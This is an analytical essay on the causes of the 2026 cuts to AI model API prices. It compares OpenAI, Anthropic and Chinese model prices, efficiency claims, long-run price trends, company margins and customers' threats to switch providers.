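| 11 June | OpenAI | Bloomberg reports that it is considering price cuts |
| 26 June | OpenAI | Announces Luna at $1/$6 and Terra at $2.50/$15 |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Launches Sonnet 5 at a promotional $2/$10 |
| Second week of July | Meta | Launches Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25/$4.25 |
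| Mid-July | xAI | Launches Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 |
| 16 July | Moonshot | Launches Kimi K3 at $3/$15 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Launches Opus 5 at $5/$25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% |
| 31 July | DeepSeek | Releases a better V4 Flash at the old price |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Cancels the increase for Sonnet 5 |
| 17 August | DeepSeek | Raises its prices |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cuts Sol by 20% for input and 33% for output, temporarily |

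The new V4 Flash came out the day after OpenAI's first cuts, so its release cannot have prompted them unless OpenAI knew or guessed that it was coming. Kimi K3 cannot be the reason OpenAI began to think about cuts, because five weeks before K3 came out, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering them. K3 could still have affected the size and timing of the cuts.

The order of events cannot show that one caused another, especially when so many happened within a few weeks. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* counted three companies that had released cheaper models in eight days, two of them American (Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI) and one Chinese (Moonshot).

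Pressure from China also began before Kimi K3. Axios reported that companies were already moving from expensive models to Chinese ones when Kimi K3 came out. In late May, *Why Chinese AI Now Costs 30 Times Less Than American Models* contrasted the low prices at DeepSeek and Xiaomi with the increase at OpenAI. If low Chinese prices had quickly pushed American prices down, OpenAI would probably have launched GPT-5.6 at lower prices in June. Anyone who credits the cuts to China therefore has to explain what changed in July. Kimi K3's release is a reasonable candidate because the model was nearly as capable as the best American ones, but Meta and xAI also became more serious competitors that month.

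Anthropic charged the same for Opus 5 as for the previous Opus models, so there is no price cut to explain. The decision on Sonnet 5 came 25 days after Kimi K3 and eleven days after OpenAI's cuts, so Anthropic could have been responding to either.

### Which models became cheaper

If Chinese competition drove the cuts, they should have been deepest where Chinese models had the largest price advantage. The next table compares four American models with the Chinese model closest to each in ability on 29 July, the day before OpenAI's cuts. The scores are from Artificial Analysis's July index, and the job is the same as earlier, with 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens.

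| American model (score) | Cost of the job | Closest Chinese model (score) | Cost of the job | Cut by the end of August, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (60) | $2.00 | Kimi K3 (57) | $0.60 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | $1.10 | Kimi K3 (57) | $0.60 | 20% / 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (55) | $0.55 | Kimi K3 (57) | $0.60 | 20% / 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (51) | $0.22 | GLM-5.2 (51) | $0.23 | 80% / 80% |

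Luna had the deepest cut, although it already cost about the same as GLM-5.2. Fable 5's price did not change, although it was more than three times as expensive as Kimi K3. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect if Chinese competition had caused the cuts.

Chinese competition is a more plausible cause if OpenAI was looking at the cheapest Chinese models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash did the job for 2 cents, and the version released on 31 July scored 50, one point below Luna. OpenAI may have expected DeepSeek to improve the model at that price. Asia Business Daily interpreted the cut as a move to bring Luna's price close to those of low-cost Chinese models.

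Even on that reading, other causes could have produced the same pattern. Customers use cheap models for simple, high-volume work, and can easily switch to another model, whatever country it comes from. A small price difference matters more to these customers than to a firm that needs the best available model.

Fable 5 also kept its list price despite American competition from Sol, which scored one point lower but did the same job for 45% less. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), written for the investment data company PitchBook, attributed Anthropic's high prices to the staff time wasted when models fail. Rolfes estimated that a finished task, including that time, costs $2.56 on Opus 4.8 and $5.83 on Muse Spark, but he assumed the success rates instead of measuring them.

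Ramp's economist, Kharazian, told Roytburg that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking. Opus 5 may have helped Anthropic maintain Fable's price, because customers who found Fable too expensive could switch to Opus 5, which was nearly as good at half the price, and still pay Anthropic.

Rolfes thought in July that the only real price war was among the cheapest models. He said he would accept that it had spread if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of a flagship by 15% or more before 31 August. OpenAI's discount on Sol met that condition ten days before the deadline, although it was temporary. In its report on the discount, Reuters mentioned growing competition from both Anthropic and Chinese models but did not say which mattered more.

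### OpenAI's efficiency explanation

When OpenAI announced the July cuts, it said it was passing savings on to customers. A day earlier, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) had attributed the savings to engineering work, much of which OpenAI used Sol itself to do.

Sol rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. This and related improvements reduced the total cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Each correct draft saves the large model a slow step. OpenAI said Sol's work on this technique improved token generation by more than 15%.

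OpenAI also spread requests more evenly across its machines, so fewer chips sat idle. It described the saving as dramatic but gave no figure.

The 20% is enough to explain Terra's price cut. If Terra's serving cost also fell by 20%, OpenAI could lower the price by 20% and keep the same percentage margin. For Luna, the same saving would leave the new price above the serving cost only if:

*0.2 × old price ≥ 0.8 × old cost*

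*old price ≥ 4 × old cost*

Luna's old output price was $6 per million tokens, so its old serving cost could have been at most $1.50, and OpenAI would have needed a margin of at least 75% before the cut. If the 15% gain came on top of the 20% and applied to the whole cost, the old price would still have needed to be about three and a half times the old cost.

To keep the same percentage margin on Luna, OpenAI would have had to cut the model's serving cost by 80%. The published figures are far lower, and OpenAI reported them for its work on Sol. Sol's list price did not change on 30 July, although its customers got faster service.

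The timing is also hard to explain. OpenAI credited "years of improvements", but it must already have had most of them when it set Luna's price in June. Some of the engineering with Sol may have been newer. OpenAI may also have made larger savings on Luna that it did not publish, or it may have decided that Luna's launch price was too high.

Lower costs and competition can also both contribute to a price cut. A company whose costs fall can afford to charge less, but it can keep the saving if its customers have no alternative. Even a company without rivals would usually pass on some of the saving, because each extra sale has become more profitable. Greater efficiency may have made it possible for OpenAI to cut its prices, and competition may have led it to do so in July.

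OpenAI's engineers also wrote that demand was growing faster than computing capacity, which normally gives a company little reason to lower its prices. But if the 20% saving came entirely from using less machine time, the same machines could produce 25% more tokens, and OpenAI could sell some of the extra capacity at lower prices.

Roytburg reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described Luna as cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September. Luna did cost less than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Her remark shows that OpenAI wanted investors to compare its prices with Chinese ones, but she made it almost six weeks after the cut, and it does not explain why OpenAI lowered the price.

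Friar also said that OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew 32% from June to July. If that is right, OpenAI was gaining business before it lowered any prices, and the cuts do not look like an emergency response to customers leaving.

Anthropic's reasons are harder to test because, as The Stack reported, it gave none for keeping Sonnet 5 at $2/$10.

### Competition between American companies

Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that in June OpenAI was considering cutting token prices because it expected Anthropic to lower its own. The discussions were at an early stage, and OpenAI was considering cuts only if Anthropic also made them. Bloomberg did not mention Chinese models in its account of OpenAI's thinking.

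Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a third less than Sonnet 4.6, four days after OpenAI had announced the more expensive Terra. The July cut lowered Terra's input price to $2, the same as Sonnet 5's. A Reuters story in The Standard concluded that OpenAI was putting pressure on Anthropic, but it compared the cheaper Terra with Sonnet 4.6, at $3/$15, rather than with Sonnet 5. Terra's output price was still 20% higher than Sonnet 5's.

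OpenAI's other new prices are also close to those of American rivals:

| OpenAI model after its cut | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, $0.20/$1.20 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $0.25/$1.50: Luna 20% cheaper for both | MiniMax M3, $0.30/$1.20: Luna 33% cheaper for input, same for output |
| Terra, $2/$12 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $2/$12: same price | Kimi K3, $3/$15: Terra 33% cheaper for input, 20% for output |
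| Sol, $4/$20 | Claude Opus 5, $5/$25: Sol 20% cheaper for both | Kimi K3, $3/$15: Sol 33% more expensive for both |

Companies choose round numbers, so some of these matches are probably coincidences. Sol's match is the most persuasive. Before the discount, its output price was $30, above Opus 5's $25. Outlook Business noted that the discount made Sol cheaper than both Opus 5 and Fable 5 for input and output. Sol still cost more than Kimi K3.

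Willison, an independent software developer, moved one of his demonstration websites from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to OpenAI's Luna in response to Luna's new price. This shows that OpenAI could gain customers from the cut without taking them from a Chinese company, though one small website is weak evidence of what other customers did.

xAI and Meta put pressure on the same part of the market. Axios reported that Grok 4.5 cost the same as Luna had before its cut, which was true only of output. Rolfes lists Grok 4.5 at $2/$6, which is also what xAI later charged for Grok 4.7, so xAI did not lower its price between the two. Meta can afford to make little or no profit on Muse Spark because it earns its money from advertising. In Rolfes's view, Meta wants cheap AI models everywhere and does not need to make money by selling them.

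American companies continued to match each other's prices in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10/$50, the same price as Fable, and GPT-6 Sol launched at $2/$10, the same price as Sonnet 5. Anthropic cut Fable to $8/$40 on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra launched at that price eight days later. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2/$10 a month after GPT-6 Sol, so in that case a Chinese company may have been following an American one.

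OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. They filed their first papers a week apart in June, according to PitchBook (2026). Selling shares gives the companies a reason to cut prices, because rapid growth impresses investors, but also a reason to keep them up, because investors want profit. The analysts in the Reuters story expected lower prices to increase use but strain both companies' finances.

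### Customers' resistance to large bills

Businesses were complaining about the cost of AI well before Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported on 2 June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." It also cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that "the value didn't arrive" after companies invested in AI.

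A customer whose AI bill is too high can use AI less, switch to a cheaper model from the same company, or switch to a competitor, which need not be Chinese. Even without DeepSeek or Moonshot, OpenAI would have had some reason to offer a cheaper model to customers who were about to cut their use.

Chinese models did give customers more leverage when they complained about prices. In June, Semafor relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some customers saved up to 95% by using open models for most tasks and keeping the best American models for difficult ones. The switching tools that OODA Loop described divide tasks this way automatically, so a firm that has one can move part of its work away from OpenAI in an afternoon.

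Chinese competition and customers' resistance to their bills therefore overlap as explanations for the cuts. Axios connected the two in its report on the July cuts, saying that cheaper Chinese models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their own models were worth the extra cost.

### The long-run fall in prices

Prices were falling long before the summer of 2026, so some cuts would have been likely anyway. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used 62 published input prices from 2020 to early 2026 to estimate half-lives, the time a price takes to fall by half. The half-life was 1.10 years for cheap models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The time needed for any given fall is:

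*half-life × log₂(old price ÷ new price)*

On this trend, an 80% fall in the price of a cheap model takes 1.10 × log₂(5), or about 2.6 years, and a 20% fall in a mid-tier price takes 1.55 × log₂(1.25), or about six months. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% five weeks after announcing the models. The trend would have lowered Luna's price by about 6% and Terra's by about 4% in that time.

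However, the trend describes prices across successive models, while OpenAI cut the prices of existing models. Luna's new price was hardly lower than GPT-5.4 nano's. The cut was as large as 80% partly because Luna's original price was well above those of OpenAI's earlier cheap models.

The estimates are also rough. The fitted curves explain only 19% of the variation in prices for cheap models and 31% for mid-tier ones. For flagships they explain 3%, so there is no clear long-run decline to compare Fable 5's price with. Because Du sorts models into tiers by price, a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another tier, as Luna would have when its input price fell from $1 to $0.20. The estimates can therefore miss some of the largest falls.

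Du also found that at equal quality, costs fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. If that fall had been steady, costs would have halved about every four and a half months and fallen 80% in about eleven months. OpenAI claimed a faster fall for Luna, putting its cost per task about 94% below that of models that had been among the best a year earlier.

The trend reflects earlier improvements in technology and earlier competition, so it is not a separate cause. Du attributes almost all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, which supports the kind of explanation OpenAI gave. But Du finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 model went on sale at $0.14 for input, and interprets this as the start of a period driven by competition.

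That evidence is weaker than it looks. Du tested every possible date and chose the one with the strongest result, which makes it easier to find a break by chance. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same month at a sixth of GPT-4's input price, which could also explain the break.

### Do the new prices cover costs?

If OpenAI was selling Luna at a loss, lower serving costs cannot fully explain the cut. A price below cost suggests OpenAI was trying to win or keep customers. It may instead have accepted a smaller margin while still making money on each request.

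Rolfes's estimate suggests that Luna sells at a loss. He puts the cost of serving a frontier model at $6 to $8 per million output tokens and uses the midpoint, $7, for every model in his comparison. At the July prices, this gives a margin of 77% on Sol, 72% on Opus 4.8 and −17% on Luna. The assumed cost is almost six times Luna's new price of $1.20.

PitchBook sells its research to investors and has no obvious interest in making Luna look unprofitable. But using one cost for every model is unrealistic, because small models need much less computing than large ones. The hosting company Doubleword sells V4 Flash, which is about as capable as Luna, for $0.18 per million output tokens. Unless Doubleword is losing a lot of money, a model of Luna's ability can cost far less than $7 to serve. Doubleword has limited capacity for immediate replies, so its price may be lower than a large service could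 sustain.

With the 20% saving, OpenAI breaks even on Luna's output if serving it used to cost $1.50, which is between Doubleword's price and Rolfes's estimate. OpenAI has not published Luna's size or serving cost, so it is uncertain whether the company loses money on the model, but a smaller margin seems more likely than a loss. OpenAI had sold GPT-5.4 nano at almost the same price, and in September it charged less than half as much for output from GPT-6 Luna.

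The companies' accounts are only partial evidence, because they combine all models and include costs unrelated to serving paying customers. Anthropic published its figures in its share prospectus in October. It had an interest in looking profitable, though it could be sued for misstating its results. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. According to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, the computing costs include training new models, and Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million, or 8% of revenue.

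Anthropic's prices as a whole therefore more than covered the cost of serving its models in the spring, and apparently still did in the summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic could afford to keep Sonnet 5 at $2/$10, although its accounts do not show whether Sonnet 5 itself was profitable.

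PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at about 44% for the second quarter. That now looks low, since all of Anthropic's computing, including training, cost only 48% of revenue. The estimate could still be right if other direct costs, such as payments to cloud companies that resell Claude, were large. SemiAnalysis, which makes its own estimates of the companies' finances, praised Anthropic's pricing power and gross margins, but its view of the company is unusually favourable, with a future value of $6 trillion as its most likely case.

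OpenAI was losing much more money. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Revenue grew by nearly half to $10 billion, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

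These losses mean that investors were paying for a large part of OpenAI's activities, so the company could have sold some models at a loss for a while. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Journal's judgement that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". But the losses also include research, training, staff and the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, so they do not show that OpenAI sells Luna below cost.

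OpenAI gave these figures to investors it may want more money from. Its revenue figures have caused confusion before. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Selling below cost is more dangerous for an AI company than for most software companies. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that the cost of running a model generally grows in proportion to sales. If a company spends $1.20 to earn each dollar of revenue from Luna, getting ten times as many customers would make its loss ten times as large.

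Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Because Anthropic must pay for most of this computing capacity whether or not it uses it, serving another request costs little if some of the capacity would otherwise sit idle. A lower price can then make sense even if it doesn't cover the full cost of the machines. Such contracts could push prices down in the coming years even without Chinese competition.

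### Low use and the threat of switching

Only 3.6% of American businesses on Ramp used a platform offering open and Chinese models in August. Chinese competition could still have forced OpenAI to change its prices, because a company may lower its prices to keep customers from leaving, and few would leave if that worked.

Suppose a firm pays OpenAI $100,000 a year. A Chinese model could do the same work for $30,000, but the firm would have to spend $50,000 on testing and moving its software, so switching would save it $20,000 in the first year. If OpenAI cuts the bill to just under $80,000, the firm would save nothing by switching that year. Ramp would not count it as a user of Chinese models, although a Chinese model was the reason for the cut.

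The threat depends on how easily the firm could switch. If legal checks and security concerns added another $40,000, the Chinese model would cost $120,000 in the first year and OpenAI would not need to lower its price. For example, a cautious company might avoid a supplier that the government could soon ban. In early August, *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, reported that Washington was threatening sanctions after Kimi K3's success.

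The argument that US companies cut prices because customers might switch to Chinese models is hard to disprove, because it is consistent with both low and high use of those models. Evidence that customers were able and willing to switch therefore matters more than Ramp's 3.6% figure. Vercel's customers can switch easily, and the share of their tokens going to open-weight models rose from 11% in April to 36% in July, mostly before OpenAI's first cut, so the threat of such firms switching was real. Many of them also had cheap American alternatives that carried no risk of sanctions.

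OpenAI cut Luna's list price for all customers, including those who had no intention of leaving. It could instead have offered private discounts to the large customers it was most likely to lose. After an 80% cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to bring in the same revenue. The cut makes more sense if OpenAI was trying to attract new work as well as keep its existing customers. 金融界 reported in November that OpenAI had lowered prices on its newest models to win more business customers.

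Price changes in August and September give limited evidence of how much DeepSeek's prices mattered. DeepSeek's price increase on 17 August left V4 Flash with little or no price advantage over Luna, so OpenAI had less reason to cut Luna again. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash at $0.15/$0.60 off-peak, cheaper than Luna for both input and output. Twelve days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10/$0.50, undercutting DeepSeek on both. OpenAI must have been developing the model for much longer than twelve days, but it could have chosen the price in the last week.
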